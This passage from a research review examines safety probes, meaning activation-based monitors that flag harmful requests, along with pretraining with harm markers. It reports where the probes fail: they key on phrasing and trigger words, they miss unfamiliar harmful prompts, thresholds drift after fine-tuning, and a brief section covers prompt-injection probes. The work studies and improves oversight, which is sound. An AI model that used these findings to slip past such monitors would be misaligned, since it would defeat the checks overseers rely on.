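Sam and colleagues generated answers in two ways. Ordinary decoding picks each token at random from the model's few most likely candidates. SafeBeam keeps several partial answers at once and extends each in several ways. It then computes the probability that the marker would come next after each extension, discards the half where the marker is most likely, and keeps the most probable answers from the rest.

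They tested the models at three stages: straight after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included refusals, and after further training on mathematics.

| Stage | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | about 20% | 0% |

The base model trained without safety data was the least safe under ordinary decoding, so the data clearly helped. Including the data from the start gave the clearest separation, but that model was the safest only when its answers were generated with SafeBeam.

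The middle row is the least informative because, after instruction tuning, no model gave harmful answers to more than about 6% of requests, which leaves little room for differences. The rate reached about 35% for the base models and about 60% for the mathematics-trained models. Despite SafeBeam's advantage, models using it with an earlier start refused slightly more harmless requests, although the answers they did give were more helpful.

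### Why the marker helps one method and not the other

The way the marker works explains much of this pattern. A model that predicted it perfectly would follow a simple rule:

P(marker comes next) ≈ 0.05 × P(this page is one that the scorers flagged)

Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability that one continuation of an answer belongs to a flagged page, and a 10% probability that another does. It gives the marker a probability of about 4% after the first and 0.5% after the second. These small probabilities are enough for SafeBeam because it only compares them to see which is larger.

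A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation by a vector for that token, after some rescaling, which is nearly the same calculation as a linear probe. Pretraining with the marker therefore comes close to fitting a linear probe for "flagged page" at the final layer. Sam and colleagues then probed that same layer, so the rise in AUC is unsurprising.

SafeBeam uses this built-in probe at every step, but ordinary decoding doesn't, so a model can clearly represent that its answer is becoming harmful and still continue it. In this experiment, clearer separation went with safer behavior only when the decoding method used the separated signal.

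That fits the toxicity results for steering, which also uses the direction, but not those for prompting. Prompting makes no explicit use of a direction, yet it also worked better on the model with 10% toxic data. A better representation may sometimes help even when the method doesn't explicitly extract it, or the toxic data may have made prompting more effective for a different reason.

### More safety data or earlier safety data?

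Sam and colleagues acknowledge that starting earlier also means training on more safety data. If the mixture stays the same after safety data is added, the model that starts at 0% trains on that mixture for all 600 billion tokens, the 20% model for 480 billion, and the 60% model for 240 billion. But the amount of safety data alone can't explain the results under ordinary decoding, because the models that started at 0% had the most and usually weren't the safest.

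The other two results don't rule out quantity as the cause. AUC increased with an earlier start, and SafeBeam worked best with the earliest start, as expected if the cause were more safety data and more practice at predicting the marker. Quantity could explain the entire link between timing and separation.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They added short first-person comments to about 10% of pretraining documents, in which an imagined assistant reflects on the text in light of a written set of values. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model on these comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and introduced the comments to another only in the final stage. The second model had already been trained on the documents without comments, so in the final stage they trained it only to predict the comments. Both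 models therefore learned from exactly the same tokens.

Timing still affected choices on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, where the early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late one. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference was only about 4 points. The late model did at least as well as the early one at refusing harmful requests. Refusal is the behavior closest to what Sam and colleagues measured, so this supports their finding that the earliest start is not the safest under ordinary decoding. Minder and colleagues compared behavior, so their results don't show whether an early start improves separation when the amount of data is the same.

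The text a model is trained on last may also matter, since safety text protected refusal in Lu and colleagues' experiment only when it came last. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, every model trained on safety data kept getting it until the end. The order therefore can't explain the differences among those models, but it could explain part of their advantage over the model trained without safety data.

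### The concept or the annotator's label

The marker and the probe both depend on the same rubric, which covers much more than harm. A page can score 1 for containing the word "damn", 2 for a brief mention of religious beliefs or mild medical advice without a disclaimer, and 4 for a conspiracy theory. A page about a vaccine conspiracy and a page of violent threats have little in common except that both score high. A model that learns to predict the marker may be learning what this rubric penalizes.

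GPT-4o-mini scored only a sample of the pages. To score the whole corpus, Maini and colleagues used a small classifier trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores and another language model given the same rubric. They took the higher of the two scores because they cared more about catching unsafe pages than about avoiding false alarms. As a result, they report, the combined scorer rated too many safe pages as unsafe.

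Even a low rate of false alarms matters because most pages are safe. If one page in 1,000 is severely harmful and a scorer wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about ten false alarms for every correct flag. A model learns from the pages that carry the marker, and if most of those are harmless, it may most easily learn a topic or tone that triggers the scorer.

The markers themselves give the model another shortcut. They appear at 5% of positions in a flagged page, so the first one comes after about 20 tokens on average. After one marker, the model can predict more without using the content, because the page must be flagged. If 100 tokens go by without a marker, the page is almost certainly not flagged, since a flagged page would have less than a 1% chance of such a gap. The model therefore has to judge the content mainly near the start of a page.

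Sam and colleagues' probe can't show how much this matters, because its labels come from the same rubric. A model that had learned the rubric's quirks would score better than one that had learned what harm is. They also compared the models only with each other, not with a text-only baseline, so it isn't clear how close a word-counting classifier would come to an AUC of 0.8.

The best evidence that models learn something more general from the marker is behavioral. SafeBeam reduced harmful answers to requests, which look quite different from web pages, and a separate judge with different instructions decided which answers were harmful. A model that had learned only the scorers' quirks would be unlikely to improve so much. The models probably learned both the quirks and something more general. Probing them with human-labelled requests, including harmless ones on alarming subjects, would help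 show how much of each they learned.

### Warning about something and doing it

A model still learns to predict harmful text when that text is marked as harmful. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tests whether a warning changes what a model learns from the text around it. Enkhbayar fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on computer code containing security flaws. One version of the training data had no warnings, and another had warnings such as "DO NOT USE". He then asked the model for ordinary programs and counted how many had the flaws.

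| Fine-tuning data | Outputs with flaws (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7 |
| Flawed code without warnings | 83.3 |
| Flawed code with warnings | 76.7 |
| Descriptions of flaws, without code | 33.3 |
| Passing references in stories and news | 23.3 |
| Secure code only | 10.0 |

The warnings made little difference. Enkhbayar calls the two rates statistically indistinguishable, but they could still differ. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition, and with so few, a real difference of 15 points could easily go undetected. The rise from 16.7% to 76.7% is too large to be explained by the small sample.

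To find out why, he studied a different model, with 2 billion parameters, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. One feature associated with running code had a strength of 150 to 180 when the model wrote flawed code, with or without a warning, and less than 20 when it wrote secure code. A linear probe trained only on flawed code without warnings also flagged all the flawed code with warnings.

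Enkhbayar's evidence shows that the model's representations of warning about a flaw and producing it overlap, and that a probe can detect the subject of a text without distinguishing a warning from an instruction. It does not establish his stronger conclusion that the model represents the two as the same operation. The same kind of flawed code appears in both cases, so a feature that detects such code should be active in both. The model could also have a separate feature for the warning, and it must represent warnings somehow, because every output of the model trained on them contained one.

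The same could be true of a probe for harmful web pages. A page that explains why a poison is dangerous and a page that recommends it share most of their vocabulary. In Maini and colleagues' data, the harmful original carries markers that the rewritten version lacks, which could help a model tell them apart. But in Enkhbayar's data, the warning always came with the flawed code. His descriptions without code are closer to the rewritten pages, and they raised the rate of flaws much less.

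Enkhbayar's result also suggests why marked text might help SafeBeam more than it helps ordinary decoding. If a model learns harmful text and its marker together, ordinary decoding can reproduce both, while a method that steers away from the marker should avoid much of the harmful text too. He didn't try the equivalent for code, which would be blocking the warning to see whether the model then writes secure code or insecure code without the warning.

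## Dangerous requests: probes that learned phrasing and trigger words

Sam and colleagues' probes classified whole web pages with AUCs near 0.8. Probes usually do far better on short requests to a chat model, such as "How to make a bomb". Several groups have reported near-perfect accuracy on these and proposed using probes to catch dangerous requests. In *False Sense of Security* (Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues argue that these probes mostly detect phrasing and alarming words.

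### Accurate only on familiar data

Wang and colleagues studied seven chat models from three families (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5), with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt. They combined one harmful dataset with one harmless one, trained a support vector machine on four-fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes using the boundary with the widest gap between them.

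Accuracy on this familiar data was above 98% for every model. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, which both consist of questions. The researchers then tested the probes on harmless prompts from Dolly and harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, none of which were used in training. The table gives the range across the seven models, in percent.

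| Harmful training data | Accuracy on familiar data | Dolly prompts passed | HarmBench requests flagged | AdvBench requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

The probes missed most of the harmful requests, and using a larger model didn't reliably help. After training on BeaverTailsEval, the probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama detected 42% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, while the one on the 70-billion-parameter Llama detected 17%.

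Wang and colleagues reported accuracy rather than AUC, so part of the drop could come from a threshold that suits one dataset but not another. The threshold is unlikely to explain all of it, because in 5 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful AdvBench requests. For example, the larger Llama's probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 5.4% of Dolly and 0.4% of AdvBench.

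### What the probes were detecting

As a text-only baseline, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each word or short phrase as a separate piece of evidence. The classifiers scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, mostly above 95%. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting words, though this result doesn't show that probes actually work that way.

The next test separated phrasing from content. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". All the cleaned prompts were harmless, but the probes classified only 8% to 37% of them as harmless and the rest as malicious.

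GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, and the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the new versions as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original phrasing had triggered the false alarms.

That is probably right, but the probes may also have let the cleaned prompts through because GPT-4o's rewording made them unfamiliar. In the earlier experiment, the probes let through most prompts from unfamiliar datasets, whether harmful or not. The researchers reworded only the cleaned prompts. Rewording the original harmful requests as well would have shown whether the probes still flagged them.

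Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on the harmless half of XSTest, the set of alarming-sounding prompts on which Tsatsos trained his probes. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts. The researchers attribute this to trigger words, but many of the prompts are also short questions, so phrasing may account for some of the false alarms.

The choice of layer made little difference. Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models were 94% to 99.9% accurate on data similar to their training data, but detected only 23% to 46% of the requests in AdvBench. The first layer's accuracy of 94% to 98% suggests that the probes could rely on individual words, because at that point a model has barely begun to combine the words of a prompt.

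### A probe with no notion of harm

A constructed pair of datasets shows how a probe can make all these mistakes. Suppose every harmful training prompt is a question, and half of them contain an alarming word:

- "How can I poison a dog?"
- "What should I say to get her password?"

The harmless prompts are all commands without alarming words:

- "Write a poem about autumn."
- "List three uses for vinegar."

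Suppose also that the activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for a question and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the prompt contains an alarming word. The harmful mean is (1, 0.5) and the harmless mean is (0, 0), so the difference in means is w = (1, 0.5). With the boundary halfway between the means, the probe is:

score = question + 0.5 × alarming word − 0.625

It classifies every training prompt correctly, and every new prompt from the same two sources. But it does badly elsewhere:

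| New prompt | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a guide to poisoning a dog." | −0.125 | Harmless (wrong) |
| "How can I feed a dog?" | 0.375 | Harmful (wrong) |
| "Explain how to feed a dog." | −0.625 | Harmless (right) |
| "How can I kill a Python process?" | 0.875 | Harmful (wrong) |

This probe does not represent harm. Wang and colleagues found that it misses harmful requests from unfamiliar sources and flags a prompt even after its harmful content has been removed, though it classifies that content-free version correctly once the prompt is rephrased. It also wrongly flags harmless requests that contain the word "kill".

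Real datasets differ in similar ways. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions, so a probe that learned this difference in form would tend to classify AdvBench prompts as harmless. Form can't be the only cue, because Dolly also contains many questions and the probes classified most of them as harmless.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found that every harmful prompt from AdvBench ended in a full stop, while almost no harmless prompt from Alpaca did. The final punctuation alone separated the two datasets with an AUC above 0.99.

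### What the failures say about the models

High accuracy on such datasets doesn't show that a model represents harmfulness, or which base models separate the concept best. If a classifier can reach 95% or more from wording alone, every model will score close to 100%, whatever it has learned about harm.

The probes could have failed even if the models have the concept of harm, because a direction for phrasing fit the training data as well as one for harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the chat models whether each prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. Nobody fitted the models to these labels, so they could hardly have relied on quirks of a training set. But they could still have relied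 on alarming words, and asking them about the cleaned prompts and XSTest would have been a harder test.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along the directions in which they vary most. Harmful and cleaned prompts fell into the same clusters, which the researchers take as evidence that structure influences the activations more than meaning does. But a concept can be easy to read from the activations without being a main source of variation. In the 12 small models that Llorente-Saguer studied, the harm direction was almost perpendicular (82 degrees on average) to the direction in which harmless prompts varied most, so a plot like this could easily fail to show it.

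The evidence about pretraining is thin. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments, including those with cleaned and rephrased prompts, on chat models. They tested three base models in a single setting, with Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval for training and AdvBench for testing. Accuracy on familiar data was again above 99%. The share of AdvBench that the probes caught was:

| Model | Base model (%) | Chat model (%) |
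|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 33.1 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 45.7 | 43.4 |

The paper describes the chat models as marginally better on unfamiliar data, but that is true only of Gemma. The failure evidently doesn't depend on post-training. Testing whether these base models also contain a usable direction for harm requires better training data for the probe.

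### Better probes or better data?

Replacing the linear probe with a more flexible classifier has helped little. Wang and colleagues tried logistic regression and a small neural network on one Gemma model, and both still classified at least 70% of the cleaned prompts as malicious. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that a neural network did worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar datasets, with an AUC of 0.841 against 0.912.

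Fomin's linear probe did benefit from more varied training data. He collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and ordinary text. He then trained on all but one dataset at a time and tested on the one left out. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the probe caught 91% of the prompts in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model caught at most 42% of AdvBench.

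Training on a variety of datasets helps only to a limited extent because each dataset has its own style. A classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time using Llama's activations. Most of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so identifying the dataset usually revealed the label. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identify datasets. None raised accuracy on the held-out datasets by more than 0.7 percentage points.

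Removing a known shortcut seems to work better. Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation from every prompt and computed a direction from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in base models, chat models, and chat models that others had altered to stop them refusing. A version he optimized for AUC separated HarmBench from XSTest's harmless prompts with an average AUC of 0.979. Neither dataset was in the training data.

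This partly answers Wang and colleagues, and it covers base models. However, AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct requests, so transfer between them is an easier test than transfer from ForbiddenQuestions to AdvBench. Llorente-Saguer also had no word-count baseline.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested a very similar method on harder examples. He used language models to write 450 pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate on the same topic, and reviewed every pair by hand. A pair might contrast deploying malware with analyzing it after an attack. He tested five chat models, including two whose refusal behavior others had modified. On his main set of 70 pairs, the AUC was between 0.70 and 0.86, compared with more than 0.99 on the usual kind of data.

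At thresholds set beforehand, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. They flagged almost none of XSTest's harmless prompts, so a probe can pass that test and still flag most legitimate requests about dangerous subjects.

Schwarz's probes did pick up something besides vocabulary. Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher in 83% to 93% of cases, while text-only classifiers trained on the same broad data fell to AUCs of 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance. Schwarz's non-linear probes, also trained on that data, raised fewer false alarms but missed at least a third of the harmful requests.

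Probes trained on pairs of requests matched by topic reached AUCs between 0.980 and 0.995 on held-out pairs in three models. But a word-based classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, so much of the difference between the requests could still be detected from their wording. A language model can still word two requests differently when their topics match.

Matched data has also helped with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that position in the conversation and text length alone gave an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. They then added the same conversations without the injection to the training data, along with harmless text in the same format. In applications the probes had seen in training,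 false alarms on injection-free conversations fell from 41–80% to 4–27%.

In new applications, the probes trained on matched examples still raised few false alarms, but they missed more attacks. At the default threshold, they typically caught 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probes. Training on matched examples taught the probes what to ignore more reliably than it taught them to recognize an attack in a new setting.

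Another approach uses chat models' ability to classify requests when asked. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended an instruction to classify the prompt and probed the activation at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 4 points. Asking for a label of "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". The gain therefore came mainly from asking the model to classify, and David and Fomin don't claim that their probe reads harmfulness itself.

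Schwarz, Kale and Vishwanath, and David and Fomin all used post-trained models, so their repairs are weak evidence of what pretraining alone provides. Tsatsos offers a closer check for base models. His probes clearly beat text-only classifiers on XSTest, but their lead was mostly smaller on an independent dataset.

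## Dangerous requests: a probe trained on a base model and reused on its successors

Tsatsos tested whether a probe for harmful requests, trained on a base model, still works on models made from it. He used the base models Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B (7B means 7 billion parameters). Each has two successors, a chat model from its original developer and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by distillation, fine-tuning each base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

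He trained a logistic regression on the base model's activations, averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt. He then applied it to both successors at the same layer, with the same weights, offset and activation scaling. All the models received the prompts without chat formatting, so only the models differed.

He also looked at versions of the base models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had barely changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's, so he left these versions out of the main study.

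### Prompts that share their alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether chat models refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others ask about violence in a video game, a historical atrocity or the private details of a fictional character. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by slightly editing safe ones but keeping the alarming words. All 450 are single questions, so a probe can't succeed by distinguishing questions from commands.

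Tsatsos grouped each safe type of prompt with its unsafe counterparts and split the data by group rather than at random. The two safe types about discrimination share their counterparts, as do the two about privacy, so there are eight groups. He trained on seven groups, tested on the eighth, and repeated this until he had tested every group. Each time, he chose the layer using only the seven training groups.

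For a second test, he trained each probe on all of XSTest and scored 2,474 prompts from elsewhere. Most come from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a much larger benchmark for the same problem. Cui and colleagues had a language model write toxic requests and rewrite them as harmless requests that still sound harmful. Three other models then voted on whether each result was safe. Tsatsos used two of the benchmark's subsets:

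- 1,319 "hard" prompts, which the panel judged safe but several leading models refused.
- 655 prompts that the panel judged toxic.

The remaining 500 are ordinary Alpaca instructions.

### The probes kept their AUC

The OR-Bench columns below compare the toxic prompts with the hard ones and leave out Alpaca.

| Base model | XSTest, base AUC | Change, distilled | Change, chat | OR-Bench, base AUC | Change, distilled | Change, chat |
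|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 0.747 | −0.010 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 | 0.669 | +0.042 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 | 0.702 | +0.011 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 | 0.840 | −0.015 | +0.011 |

The base model's probe did better on the successor than on the base model itself in 11 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was 0.015.

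The XSTest results don't rule out a somewhat larger loss. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval extends down to −0.045. The true uncertainty is greater than this interval shows, because any two of the eight probes share most of their training prompts. The agreement across four families and two datasets is better evidence than any single figure.

Tsatsos also trained new probes on the successors. In all eight cases, the new probe separated the XSTest prompts better than the original probe had in the base model, by 0.003 to 0.052. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar result for truth in the OLMo-3 models, where post-training lowered a probe's error rate at every amount of labelled data. The base models already separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well, and later training seems to have made the separation slightly clearer.

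### Why a rotated direction costs so little

The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 30° to 35° after distillation and by 17° to 34° in the chat models.

To find out whether this was unusual, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. For 35 of them, he split the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four in every possible way and subtracted one set's mean from the other's. The other three came from whether a prompt started with "How", whether it contained a capitalized word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median. Under distillation, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group directions in three families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. The length direction rotated more than the safety direction in all four families. Distillation therefore seems to have rotated directions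 in general, with no special effect on the safety direction.

A rotation of 30° sounds like a lot, but a simple model suggests that it should do little damage. Suppose the activations of harmful and harmless prompts form two round Gaussian clouds of equal size. Let d′ be the distance between their centers in standard deviations. If a probe points straight from one center to the other, then, by the formula for AUC given earlier:

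d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Now suppose the line between the centers turns by an angle θ while the probe stays where it was. The probe measures only the part of the distance that lies along its own direction, which is cos θ times the whole. A round cloud is equally wide in every direction, so the scatter in the scores stays the same. The separation along the probe is therefore:

new d′ = d′ · cos θ

For an AUC of 0.90, d′ is 1.81. A rotation of 30° multiplies this by 0.87, giving 1.57, and the AUC falls only to about 0.87. Other angles give:

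| Rotation | Share of separation kept | AUC, starting from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 17° | 96% | 0.89 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.87 |
| 35° | 82% | 0.85 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.74 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 |

The cosine falls slowly at first, so a probe can tolerate a moderate rotation, but a large one would ruin it.

Tsatsos then compared this prediction with the results by converting each AUC into a d′ and dividing the transferred probe's d′ by that of a probe trained on the successor.

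| Base model | Distilled: predicted (%) | Distilled: kept (%) | Chat: predicted (%) | Chat: kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82 | 98 | 83 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82 | 88 | 91 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86 | 92 | 95 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86 | 95 | 96 | 99 |

On the distilled models, the probes kept more than the angle predicts in all four families. On the chat models, they kept more in two families and less in the other two. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory, which is appropriate because each average comes from only four families.

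A probe can do better than predicted because real activations don't form round clusters. As in the earlier toy example, post-training may move the classes apart along a coordinate that the old probe ignores, so its scores don't change.

A new probe can use both coordinates, and how much better it does than the old one depends on the spread within each class on the second. Suppose the class averages are 2 apart on the coordinate that the old probe reads, where each class has a standard deviation of 1, and post-training moves them 1.15 apart on a second coordinate, which rotates the direction between them by 30°. If the standard deviation on the second coordinate is also 1, the best new probe has a d′ of √(2² + 1.15²) = 2.31, and the old probe's d′ of 2 is 87% of that, as predicted. If the standard deviation there is 2, the second coordinate is less informative, so the best new probe reaches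 only √(2² + 0.575²) = 2.08, and the old probe's d′ is 96% of that.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) calls directions that don't affect a probe's score "probe-invisible". Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in such directions.

The angle between two probes can mislead for a related reason. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, point out that ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, though a probe's performance depends only on dimensions in which the data vary. They weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations:

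weighted cosine of u and v = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same prompts. For example, the probes (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart, but if all prompts have the same second coordinate, both probes rank them identically and the weighted cosine is 1.

Ying and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Across their experiments, the weighted cosine between these probes and a probe trained on the second dataset accounted for at least 93% of the variation in AUC, while the ordinary cosine accounted for between 6% and 72%. They varied the data but not the model, so they did not test transfer between models. Still, their result is a good reason to measure a transferred probe's performance directly instead of inferring it from the angle between probes.

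### What the probes read beyond the words

On XSTest, the best text-only classifier that Tsatsos tried used sequences of three to five characters and had an AUC of 0.728. A classifier using single words had an AUC of 0.679, and one using prompt length had 0.508, about the same as chance. Every base model's probe beat the best text classifier on all eight held-out groups, by an average of 0.15 to 0.20.

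This is much stronger evidence than near-perfect accuracy on datasets whose harmful and harmless prompts look different. But the text classifier was trained only on about 400 prompts. If "strangle" never appeared in them, the classifier can't connect it with "kill", whereas a language model learned that connection in pretraining. Part of the probes' lead may therefore come from general information about word meanings rather than a separate representation of harm. A small text-embedding model would be a stronger baseline because it also encodes word meanings.

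On OR-Bench, the text classifier trained on XSTest had an AUC of 0.640. The probes' lead over it shrank to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.06 for Qwen2.5-14B, but stayed at 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B. For the Llama model, the confidence intervals of the probe and the classifier overlap. Tsatsos thinks these results partly reproduce the earlier finding that such probes rely on phrasing and trigger words.

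The choice of harmless prompts matters a great deal. When he compared the toxic prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions instead of the hard prompts, every probe had an AUC of at least 0.944. The same contrast appears in the share of prompts that each base model's probe flagged at its default threshold, a score of zero:

| Base model | Toxic (%) | Harmless but alarming (%) | Ordinary instructions (%) |
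|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67 | 29 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 35 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 | 42 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81 | 29 | 0 |

A filter built on these probes would block roughly a third of the harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct. The panel of models that screened OR-Bench passed as safe 16% of the prompts that experts labelled toxic. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the candidates were toxic, about 1.8% of the prompts that passed would be. For the benchmark's 80,000 prompts, that is about 1,400, which is more than the whole hard subset. That subset consists of prompts that leading models refused, and these models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts than harmless ones. It could therefore contain a much higher share of mislabelled prompts than the full benchmark. Checking a sample by hand would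 provide an estimate of that share.

### Thresholds fail where AUC does not

Tsatsos also set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

The AUC compares scores within one dataset, so it doesn't show whether a new dataset's scores are all lower. Suppose the unsafe prompts in one dataset score 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0.72 catches 90% of them. If the toxic prompts in another dataset average 0 with the same spread, that threshold catches 24%. The AUC would be the same in both datasets if the harmless prompts also scored 2 points lower in the second.

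Tsatsos found that OR-Bench's toxic prompts scored lower than XSTest's unsafe ones. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap. He trained these probes on all of XSTest, and a probe with thousands of weights can fit 450 prompts almost perfectly, giving them more extreme scores than it gives new prompts. A threshold based on those scores would be too high for any new dataset.

Thresholds can also fail when the prompts stay the same and the model changes. The base models' probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts on the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on six base models, using 3,200 prompts from the public Aegis 2.0 dataset. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged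 to the chat version of each model.

| Base model | False alarms, multiple of base rate | Harmful prompts caught, base → chat (%) | AUC, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 17.4 | 40 → 79 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.8 | 41 → 68 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.1 | 38 → 57 | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.4 | 42 → 54 | 0.916 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 41 → 54 | 0.917 → 0.921 |
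| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 37 → 43 | 0.909 → 0.913 |

The AUC barely changed, which supports Tsatsos's main result with more training prompts and three more model families. But in the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15%. The probes also caught more harmful prompts in every chat model, so post-training seems to have raised the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts.

Shire and Kim used a different dataset for OLMo-2, which they tested after each stage of post-training. Nearly all the increase in false alarms came at the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, which multiplied them by 5.9. Each of the two later stages raised them by about 5%. But the first stage also introduced the chat format, so the fine-tuning itself may not have caused the whole increase.

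To correct the false-positive rate, Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold to flag 1% of them. This required no new labels and brought the rate back to within a few percent of its target in all six chat models.

### Other tests of transfer

Tsatsos's study has several limitations. He trained on a few hundred prompts, his base models come from only two developers, and his distilled models all come from one recipe. He ran the chat models on raw text, although people normally use them with chat formatting. The labels mark requests a well-behaved model should refuse, but he didn't measure the models' behavior, so the study doesn't show whether a model with a higher AUC refuses more of those requests.

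Some fine-tuning does make probes less effective. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two chat models and then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. In 43% of the tests, the AUC fell by at least 0.05. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost AUC, so the information had mostly survived in a form that the old probes couldn't detect.

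Duan's probe trained on XSTest was the most stable of four. Its AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 8% of tests, though that figure includes updates that only compressed the model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports a worse result with the same prompts. After Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse, using only 256 or 512 examples, the AUC of ordinary XSTest probes fell by 0.05 to 0.10 on average.

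Surprisingly, this small amount of training did more harm than a developer's entire post-training. The choice of layers can't fully explain the difference. Bakker and Louizos averaged over six fixed layers, while Tsatsos chose the best layer for each probe, but when Tsatsos checked every layer with a simpler difference-in-means probe, the largest loss was 0.03. A probe that still works after one kind of fine-tuning may fail after another, perhaps because narrow training on refusals moves the activations of harmful and harmless prompts in ways that broad training doesn't.

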